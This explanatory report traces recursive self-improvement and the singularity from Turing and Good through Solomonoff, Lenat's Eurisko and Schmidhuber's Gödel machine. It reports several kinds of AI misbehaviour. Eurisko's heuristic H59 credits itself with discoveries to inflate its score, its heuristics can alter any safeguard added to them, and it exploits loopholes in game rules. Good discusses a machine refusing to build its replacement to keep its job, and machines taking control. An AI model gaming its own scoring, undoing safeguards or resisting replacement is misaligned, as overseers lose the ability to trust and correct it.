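# Recursive self-improvement and the technological singularity

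## What recursive self-improvement and the singularity mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps make a better AI system, which in turn helps make the next one. A recursive procedure takes its own output as its next input. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, explained the word "recursive" with a family tree in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* To find your ancestors, you ask who your parents are, then ask the same about each of them, and keep going. Recursive self-improvement goes the other way, from parent to child, and each AI system is supposed to be better than its parent.

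Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the middle of the twentieth century. The best-known version is from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The phrase now means that this loop speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Futurists later used the word "singularity" for a point beyond which change would be too fast or too strange to foresee. For most of this time, the subject was limited to theory, science fiction and a few experimental programs. It is now a practical matter because AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next models.

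### How a learning algorithm works

Learning algorithms produce nearly all modern AI systems. A learning algorithm adjusts a program's internal numbers, or its code, so that the program scores better on some objective. In a neural network, these numbers are called weights. The algorithm also needs data to learn from, an update rule that determines how to change the weights, and compute, the amount of calculation available.

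The smallest possible case has a single weight, *w*. The program predicts a number *y* by multiplying an input *x* by *w*, and the data consist of one example: when *x* is 2, *y* should be 6. The objective is to minimize the squared error. If *w* starts at 1, the program predicts 2, which is off by 4, so the squared error is 16. The update rule computes the gradient, which is the slope of the squared error with respect to *w*, and subtracts one tenth of it from *w*. Here the gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so *w* rises to 2.6 and the prediction to 5.2. A second round takes *w* to 2.92 and the prediction to 5.84. Further rounds bring *w* closer to the correct value, 3.

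A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns in much the same way, with an enormous number of weights. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the expert report, the largest training runs probably exceeded 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025. At first the objective is to predict the next word of a text. A later stage uses problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. As the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the model writes an attempt, a program marks the answer right or wrong, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely.

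None of this is self-improvement yet. The toy program changed *w* twice, but the squared error, the one tenth and the formula for the slope stayed as a person had set them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more generally by separating a system's state from the "updater" that proposes changes to it and the "evaluator" that guides the choice among them. Ordinary training changes only the state, so a chess network trained this way gets better at chess but not at training chess networks.

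The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy based a scale on this difference, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) adopts it. The lowest level covers programs that rewrite their own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do. At the "weak" level, a system improves within a fixed learning framework, with diminishing returns. At the "strong" level, it improves its ability to improve.

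### What a system could improve

An AI system that helps improve itself can make changes that range from superficial to fundamental, and only some of them make the next round of improvement easier.

In the shallowest form of self-improvement, a system improves only its own answer. A language model drafts a reply, criticises the draft and rewrites it without changing its weights. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, point out that such gains vanish when the session ends.

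The scaffold (or "harness", as Chen and colleagues call it), which comes next, is the ordinary program around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Because the scaffold is readable text, the model can edit it, and the edits last. A coding agent that gives itself a better testing tool may well do a better job of its next edit, so here one improvement can help produce the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that one round of this loop takes seconds, but he expects it to stall. A fixed agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may find some improvements, but the model inside gets no cleverer, and the easy gains soon run out.

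A model can also improve at a deeper level, through its training data. It can write practice problems and solutions, a checker can discard the wrong ones, and the rest can be used to train the same model or its successor. Better models write better exercises, and this continues until the checker can no longer distinguish good ones from bad.

Training on those exercises changes the weights, and whether better weights help the next round depends on what they are better at. The chess network's improvement doesn't help, but a model that has become a better programmer can, because its developers can put it to work on the next training run. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) calls a capacity "self-amplifying" if more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. He thinks programming ability is a plausible candidate, but is less sure that the capacity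 to be happy would increase along with it.

The learning rule, the network design, and the rest of the training recipe can also be changed, which alters the process that makes later improvements. If a new rule reaches the same score with half the compute, every later experiment needs half as much compute, whoever runs it. Chalmers saw this as a reason to expect machines to pass human level soon after reaching it. Biological reproduction also makes human-level minds, but people can't have smarter children by getting better at reproducing, whereas engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm and run it for longer.

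Hardware is the bottom layer. Faster chips give more compute to everything above them, so gains help every later round of improvement, but the rounds are slow. Ord separates better chip designs for existing factories from new ways of making chips, and thinks a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* likewise puts the shortest delays in software, where a round means training a new model, and the longest in chip production, where a round requires building a factory.

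Self-improvement loops that take seconds tend to change little, and those that could bring the largest gains take months or years. This matters a good deal for how fast recursive self-improvement could proceed.

Every self-improvement loop needs an evaluator to decide what "better" means, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish between bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it may also change the standard or the improvement process itself. Nearly all the papers they surveyed fall in the bounded group. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Zittrain imagined asking each new AI to refine the definition of "better" as part of the job, and concluded that descendants a few generations later might be quite different from their ancestors.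 He also took this as a sign of how hard it would be to start such a process at all.

### A toy loop

Suppose an AI system has an ability of 1.00 on some scale, and each version builds the next. How ability grows from there depends on how the gains change between versions.

| Gain in each round | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
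| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, halving each time | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, and so on | 1.10 | 1.32 | 3.60 | 67.04 |

The top row grows exponentially, doubling roughly every seven rounds. In the middle row the loop never stops and every version is better than its parent, but the gains level off about 21% above the start. Chalmers used this sequence to show how Good's argument could fail. The argument depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which is not guaranteed. In the bottom row the growth rate itself increases.

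All three rows show recursive self-improvement, but the middle one is not an explosion. Whether the top row is one depends on how long each round takes. With a 10% gain per round, ability doubles in about seven years if a round takes a year, and in about a week if it takes a day. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and thinks that people who model these loops have neglected it.

Whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time also depends on how long each round takes. Growth in the bottom row need not reach infinity. Ord works through monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on, and finds a curve that eventually grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date. To reach infinity, the rounds have to get shorter quickly. In an example from Chalmers, intelligence rises by a constant 10% per generation, but each generation is also twice as fast as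 the last. The first round takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years.

A weakness of all such calculations is that "10% better" depends on the scale used. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a fairly steady pace on the usual Elo rating. But, as Ord explains, Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their improvement looks exponential if you measure the odds of beating a fixed opponent instead. Chalmers admits that for any measure on which the explosion argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. He responds by allowing only measures that fit our ordinary sense of intelligence, which is reasonable but leaves a lot to judgment.

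### Three meanings of "singularity"

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), the philosopher Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and complained that writers mix them, often within one essay. Three matter most here.

One meaning of "singularity" is a horizon beyond which we cannot predict the future. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the word, held that minds greater than ours would create such a horizon. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) explains that the image comes from black holes. Just as an outside observer cannot see past a black hole's event horizon, we cannot see past the arrival of superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

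Another meaning of "singularity" is a period of very fast change, which is how the inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word. In this view, advances in technology speed up further advances until they transform human life. People often conflate this meaning with the prediction horizon, but the two are hard to reconcile. In a 2007 comparison of the schools of thought for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that under the strong version of the acceleration view, technology follows smooth curves, which would make the future *more* predictable.

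In the strictest, mathematical sense, a singularity is a point in time at which a quantity reaches infinity, as in the four-year example above. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) defines the technological singularity as infinite progress in finite time. Few people, if any, think that will literally happen. Sandberg regretted that the word had led critics to assume that the whole subject depends on a literal infinity, and so to dismiss it as unphysical. Ord, much like physicists, treats the infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that date.

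Chalmers uses "singularity" in yet another sense, to mean the explosion that Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. "Intelligence explosion" is the clearer name for that.

### What counts as the "self"

Researchers and companies also disagree about "recursive self-improvement", and here the disagreement changes the answer to a simple factual question: has it started?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic wrote, "We are not there yet", although its Claude models were by then writing most of the company's code. Ord, writing in August 2026, uses the term "very inclusively", counting loops in which people still do almost all the work, loops in which the AI builds an entirely new system instead of editing itself,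 and loops whose gains soon fizzle out. By that standard, recursive self-improvement began years ago. Anthropic sketches three possible futures: one in which the current trend stalls, one in which AI does most of the development work while people choose the direction, and one in which AI systems build their own successors. All three could include recursive self-improvement as Ord defines it, but only the last meets Anthropic's definition.

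The broad usage is common. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, use the term for AI speeding up AI research and development. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to signs of such speedups at Anthropic, a month before the company published its narrower definition. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, instead distinguishes two versions. In the "easy" version, AIs replace human AI researchers and develop other, better AIs. In the "hard" version, an AI rebuilds itself, changing more than its weights, and keeps the same memories and goals.

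In November 2026, Salvaggio asked what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. It could be the language model, its scaffold, the programs that grade it or the company around it, and the answer determines what has improved. He worries that a loop with no outside input degenerates. He expects copies of one model that feed on one another's output to converge, much as a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker produces a howl. The objection is strongest where answers can't be checked automatically. It is weaker against the loops that AI companies run now, because people and new experiments keep adding information to them.

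Zhang and colleagues judged in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong level of Yampolskiy's scale. That judgment also depends on what counts as the system, and they considered single systems. If a company and its models are counted together, the combined system has certainly been getting better, and the open question is how much of that improvement comes from the models.

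This report uses "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense because nearly all the evidence concerns loops that involve people. The term here means any loop in which an AI system helps produce a better AI system that is then better at producing the next, however much of the work people do. "Fully autonomous" refers to loops that run without human help.

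## 1951 to 1985: machines that design better machines

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society, the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected them to surpass human intelligence before long, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and he thought they would at some stage take control. In another warning from the same year, which the computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing considered "turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought that even if this worked, our species would feel "greatly humbled".

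Turing did not suggest in these talks that the machines would design their own successors. Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist, came closer a year later, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion*. He imagined a computer joined to an assembling machine. It would pick up parts, build a copy of itself and load the copy with its own program. Because it could learn, he added, it could also make machines better adapted to their environment. But a better adapted machine isn't necessarily a better designer, so there is no reason for improvement to speed up from one generation of McCulloch's machines to the next.

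The word "singularity" came from a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled that "some essential singularity" seemed to them to lie ahead in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. His account is a one-sentence paraphrase that gives no date and doesn't mention computers, and Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he wrote the first draft of the memoir in haste. The exact words are therefore not strong evidence of what was said.

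Von Neumann's writing suggests what he meant by the remark. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), he argued that industrial growth had been fairly safe for two centuries because it could spread over more territory and into larger political units. He thought the earth was now running out of room and that nuclear weapons had made even the largest countries insecure. He expected the crisis to grow far worse by 1980 and thought nobody could say how it would end. He was worried about geography and politics, not machine intelligence. Vinge, who quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* in 1993, also took von Neumann to mean ordinary technological progress.

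### Good's argument

I. J. Good was Turing's chief statistician for much of the Second World War, when both were breaking German codes, and they used to talk about intelligent machines, according to the filmmaker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good gave an early version of his argument about machines that design machines in a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. (A perceptron was an early neural network.) He said that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought this could lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

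The version that everyone quotes is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

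People designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design one better than itself. An explosion requires this step to repeat, with each new machine designing a better one. Ord points out that Good left this repetition implicit.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that people who quote the passage usually drop this condition. The condition is odd because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, before they could control it.

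The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good later changed his mind. In 1998, when he received a computing award, he wrote in a biographical note, which Barrat found, that "survival" should probably read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Because an ultraintelligent machine would be very expensive to build, Good also estimated its value. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though he added that "the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, before seeing the machine work. On those figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would cover the cost, but an equal chance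 of a disaster as large as the hoped-for benefit would cancel the expected gain.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He reasoned that electronic parts would run perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, but that the brain has billions of neurons working at once, so a machine that matched it would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. He suggested connecting the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers tuned to one another. The machine would learn by reward and punishment, much as a child does. A connection that had just helped produce a success would have a small chance of growing stronger, and one left unused for a while would have a small chance of weakening. He also wanted the machine to be very good at ordinary language, so that its teacher could instruct it quickly and it could later instruct the teacher.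 The radio links came to nothing, but he was right about large neural networks, language and training by reward.

Good's dates were much too early. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he guessed 1978. Three years later he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. This counts against his judgment of how hard the first machine would be to build, but leaves open what would happen after someone built one.

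### What the argument leaves open

If someone built Good's machine and it designed a better one, that would show that a further step is possible. An explosion would also require the later steps to be large and quick enough.

The gains could shrink with each step, as in the toy loop that levels off 21% above its start. In the 1962 essay, Good considered whether a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, as companies and countries can grow too large to run well. He preferred other explanations for the limits of human intelligence, such as the difficulty of carrying a bigger head, and thought it "odds on" that machines had no ceiling. His main reason for expecting large gains was a guess about costs. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, he wrote, they could probably reach a human baby's for many times the money, and a baby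 Newton's for a small percentage more. In 1965 he guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would cost twice as much as a human-level one. Nobody had yet built a machine with even a lizard's intelligence, and his guesses cover only the first steps past human level.

Good's four steps also leave out time, even though his conclusion is about speed. By "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". If each machine were 10% better than the last but took ten years to design and build, ability would need about seventy years to double.

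Manufacturing and testing may also limit progress more than design skill does. If people take 6 months to design a new generation of machines and 18 months to manufacture and test it, a designer ten times as fast would cut the total from 24 months to 18.6, and an infinitely fast one would cut it only to 18. An editor's note at the end of the 1962 essay makes a related objection, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

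This objection is partly answerable, because Good's machine surpasses people at *all* intellectual work, including planning factories and learning more from each test. The 18 months should therefore shrink as well. How far depends on how much of that time is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for physical processes to finish. Chalmers later rebuilt the argument with the missing premises spelled out, which made it much easier to see where people disagreed.

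Good also considered the possibility that a machine might refuse to design its replacement because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This may work, but progress would then depend on how fast the machine could get the equipment.

### Solomonoff's model

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on making machines draw general conclusions from data, estimated a timeline for machine self-improvement. His milestones included a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and one with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. He thought the general theory might take 1 to 50 years. About a decade after the human-level machine, he expected enough copies to match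 the world's computer scientists, whom he numbered at several thousand. About 11 years later, machines would have many times that community's capacity. Adding up his intervals puts the last milestone between the 2020s and the 2070s.

His reason for expecting such a fast finish was that the AI researchers would run on the computers they were improving. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose that computing speed has been doubling every two years and that AI researchers take over the work of keeping this going. The first doubling takes 2 years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in 1 year, and the next in half a year:

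2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

This is the same sum as in Chalmers's example, where each generation of machines runs twice as fast as the last, but here there is a reason for the speedup. The twentieth doubling takes two minutes and leaves the computers about a million times as fast as at the start. Those two minutes would have to be enough time to invent, make and install the new chips.

Solomonoff's own version is a little more complicated, because he included spending. He let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and AI together, with *c* = 1 at the start. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, which also starts at 1, and *R* is the yearly spending on AI researchers. He then wrote two equations:

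d*c*/d*t* = *R* *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* *c*

The first equation means that the community grows faster when there is more money or when computing is cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years, which was the trend at the time. Combining the equations gives

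d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Because of the *c*² term, once the community is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the rate at which it grows, and *c* reaches infinity on a definite date for any positive level of spending.

More spending brings the date closer, but less than proportionally. Solomonoff calculated that the infinity arrives after 4.62 years if a year's spending at the starting price buys AI researchers equal to the whole human community (*R* = 1). With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. (Solving the equation exactly gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier.) He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to the middle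 case, which gives his 11 years.

Solomonoff, like Ord after him, took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before that date. He thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely in those 11 years, and he compared the result to getting relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, space rockets, nuclear weapons and digital computers all in a single year. He also thought people would be foolish to use a new technology that the machines could not explain to them.

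The model's most doubtful assumption is that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the one before. Ord notes that keeping computer speeds on trend has in fact taken more and more labour. The simplified version shows how much this matters:

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Years taken by the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite speed after 4 years |
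| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady doubling every 2 years |
| 3 times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Slower and slower growth |

If the work doubles each time, AI researchers running on ever better computers only just keep up, and the steady trend continues unchanged. If it more than doubles, progress slows, even though the researchers are still improving the computers they run on. Solomonoff assumed the case in the top row. He admitted that the trend had lasted only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that confidence in the next ones was "a faith based on performance of the past".

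Ord also notes that each improvement in chips has needed more capital as well as more labour, while Solomonoff's equations leave out factories. In Solomonoff's model, money buys AI researchers, whose ideas immediately make computing cheaper. Real factories need time to produce a new generation of chips, especially when it depends on a new method. If no doubling could take less than six months, even with unlimited thinking, the first three doublings would go as before. In year 4, when the simplified model reaches infinity, computers would be 16 times as fast as at the start. Their speed would then keep doubling every six months until it reached physical limits, which is still very rapid progress.

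Solomonoff could not test any of this in 1985, because the loop he described needed a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. He reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods.

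## 1976 to 2003: the first programs built to improve themselves

A program that worked on its own methods already existed when Solomonoff published his model in 1985. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat had conceived it in 1976, after his earlier program AM made a burst of mathematical discoveries and then stopped finding new ones.

AM began with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar ideas in an hour, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the theorem that a whole number breaks down into primes in only one way.

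AM created new concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code. It stored each concept as a test, written in the programming language Lisp, that an object either passes or fails. The test for a "set of sets", for example, checks that an object is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM then looked for examples of the new concept and for patterns among them.

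Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, an MIT paper based on his partial rebuilding of Lenat's programs, traces how AM reached the prime numbers. When some but not most examples of one concept were also examples of another, one heuristic defined a new concept for the overlap. AM found that some factorisations were pairs, made a concept out of those, and looked at which numbers had such factorisations. They were the primes, such as 7, whose only factors are 1 and 7. Another heuristic then restricted addition to primes, and AM proposed that every even number is a sum of primes, a form of Goldbach's conjecture.

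AM made fewer and fewer discoveries as its definitions grew from a couple of lines of code to half a page, because small changes to the longer code rarely produced anything meaningful. Lenat decided that AM needed new heuristics for the new subjects it was reaching. He planned to treat heuristics as another subject for a program to explore.

### Eurisko

The new program, Eurisko, stored each concept as a "unit", a record with labelled entries called slots. The unit for a laser gun in a war game had slots for its type, the damage it did and its "worth" on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic was a unit too, with slots for when it applied, what it did and how well it had worked. A heuristic that modified units could therefore modify other heuristics, or itself.

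Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), describes one case step by step:

1. Eurisko had used a heuristic called H12 many times.
2. A second heuristic recommended generalising anything that had often worked, so "generalise H12" went onto the list of tasks.
3. A third heuristic found that H12 applied only when several conditions held together. It replaced the AND between them with OR.
4. The new version came up for consideration much more often but was no more often of any use, so Eurisko deleted it.
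5. Eurisko then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. Eurisko gave each of them only some chance of being followed, kept records of how they did, and in the end kept that one and a variant of another.

This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, because a lesson about writing heuristics affected how Eurisko wrote the next ones. The gains were modest. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. One was that it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute an inverse function if you are going to use it even once. None was a powerful new rule for set theory or number theory.

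Lenat had also written the program's main loop, which chose what to work on next, as a set of units so that Eurisko could improve it too, but every attempt produced bugs.

### The fleet-design tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament based on the science fiction game Traveller. Each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of warships, and the fleets then fought. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages, which Lenat entered by hand as 146 units. He also supplied a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to most human players' fleets.

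Eurisko made altered versions of the fleet and simulated battles between them. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser, turned the differences into candidate design rules, and used the rules that held up to limit later changes. Over 1,300 hours of computing time, the ships became smaller, more numerous and more heavily armoured. It made some discoveries by accident. In one battle, the only survivor on the losing side was a lifeboat too small and nimble to hit, so Eurisko made it a rule to include such a ship.

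The final fleet had 96 ships. In a typical tournament battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of them and 5 of the enemy's 20. After three more exchanges, the fleet had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. The fleet won a July 1981 tournament in San Mateo, California, that drew several hundred players, according to Metz in *ONE GENIUS' LONELY CRUSADE TO TEACH A COMPUTER COMMON SENSE*. George Johnson reports that most of its opponents surrendered within minutes.

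The organisers then changed the rules. Housman (1982), in *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of the changes, complained that some games had run for over 400 turns without a result. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet. This win is better evidence of self-improvement than the first, because something Eurisko had learned in one round of work made the next round faster. Many of its specific design rules from 1981 no longer worked, but its general heuristics did. One of them, which recommended choosing a nearly, but not quite, extreme design, quickly led to a ship with almost no defences that helped to win the 1982 final.

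After each night's run, Lenat went through Eurisko's results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and thought neither could have won without the other.

He also admitted that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules, not principles of naval design. For example, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew but carried 101, so they still had enough after the first hit left 100.

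### The heuristic that took the credit

A program that is good at finding loopholes in a game may also find them in its own scoring system. H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, soon had almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not see why. He monitored it and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture.

Lenat had trouble preventing this kind of thing because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could change any safeguard he added. He finally made a small part of the program unchangeable by the rest.

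Another heuristic held that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should go. Fortunately, it was itself machine-made, and Eurisko deleted it among the first.

### Why the discoveries ran out

Lenat's first attempts at Eurisko, from 1976, applied AM's heuristics to one another, and the results were almost always useless. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attribute this to how a program represents its subject. According to Lenat, AM had been exploring short Lisp programs, and many common mathematical ideas happen to be short Lisp programs, so a small change to one program often produced another useful idea. Lenat came to see AM's success as something of a fluke.

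Heuristics have no such connection with Lisp. The early ones each had two large blocks of code, an IF and a THEN, and many of these blocks were over a page long. Changing a random line in such a block usually breaks it. Lenat gradually split the blocks into dozens of specialised slots. For instance, many heuristics printed a message as their last step, so he gave that step its own slot. The average length of the code in a slot fell from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce sensible heuristics again.

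But this repair is temporary. As a program moves into new subjects, its old slots fill up and the code in them gets longer, as AM's definitions did. Lenat expected Eurisko to get stuck too unless it kept inventing slots, and it was adding about one slot for every seven heuristics it found. He still reported steady progress in 1983, although by then the program had run out of things to try in Traveller.

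Haase gave a related explanation, that a discovery program can continue only if its outputs can serve as its inputs. AM got from lists to numbers with a heuristic that looks for a standard form. It replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, T, so all lists of five items became the same list of five Ts, which can stand for the number 5. This was AM's most important step, but the heuristic worked only once, because it recognised just a few simple ways in which lists can differ and could do nothing further with a list of identical Ts.

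Both explanations are plausible, but neither has had a proper test. Lenat admitted that his was circular, since he used his criteria for a suitable subject to explain the same successes and failures he had drawn them from. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its results.

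### Schmidhuber's self-referential learning

Jürgen Schmidhuber took up the problem in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), which cites Eurisko as one source of its ideas. He started from genetic programming, a method that makes many altered copies of a program, keeps those that score best and repeats the process. Schmidhuber (2020) explains in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn* that the thesis applied this method to itself. One level evolves programs, the level above evolves better ways of evolving programs, and further levels sit above that.

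Schmidhuber (2017) called the thesis the first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI. Whether it was the first depends on whether you count Eurisko, which he had described as "human-assisted" and "non-autonomous". The thesis was more a design than a demonstration. According to its abstract, the experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference, and the computers of the time were far too weak to make one likely.

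From 1994, Schmidhuber worked on a system that could be tested. Its learning algorithm was part of the program it modified, and it judged each change by whether the program earned reward faster afterwards. If the program had averaged 2 points an hour since it started and 3 points an hour since its first change, the system would keep a second change only if the average after it was above 3, and would otherwise undo it. This worked in experiments, but an average can rise for reasons unrelated to the change, and nothing guaranteed that the changes were the best available. That led Schmidhuber to look for a system that could prove its changes were good.

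### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 showed how a mathematical system can contain statements about itself. It works like this:

1. The starting program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs.
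2. The proof searcher has a list of axioms, which are statements that it takes as given. They describe what each instruction does to the computer's memory, the starting program itself, what its designers know about the environment, and the objective, such as the total reward to expect over the rest of the machine's life. Computing has a cost, and so does searching for proofs.
3. While the first part gets on with its task, the second tries out short programs that write proofs. Each one can also propose a rewrite of the machine's code.
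4. The searcher looks for a proof that running the proposed rewrite at a certain moment gives a higher expected score than leaving the program as it is.
5. If it finds one while there is still time, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own code, which shows that a program can contain a complete description of itself.

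Some rewrites should be easy to justify. Suppose the machine has a trillion steps left to run and will spend 1% of them on one routine. A rewrite that takes a million steps and makes that routine twice as fast saves five billion. The proof only needs to show that the rewrite raises the machine's expected score, without calculating the score itself.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now has a higher expected score than waiting for the proof searcher to find a different one.

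The proof is short because of how step 4 defines the comparison. Leaving the program as it is includes letting the search continue, so its value already takes account of any better rewrite the search would find later. If the current program would score 100 without any changes, but would probably soon find a rewrite that brings the total to 150, leaving it alone might be worth 140. If a rewrite available today would bring the total to only 120, the machine cannot prove that it is worth making, and carries on searching. The value of a rewrite likewise takes account of the later rewrites it makes possible or rules out, so the machine doesn't need a separate proof for each level of self-improvement.

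The theorem is weaker than the phrase "globally optimal" suggests. It does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Nor does it guarantee that a rewrite the machine makes is the best possible, since it compares the rewrite only with what the machine's own searcher would otherwise have found. The theorem also depends on the axioms being accurate. If they describe a robot's battery as twice as large as it really is, the proofs will be valid, but their conclusions may not hold for the real robot.

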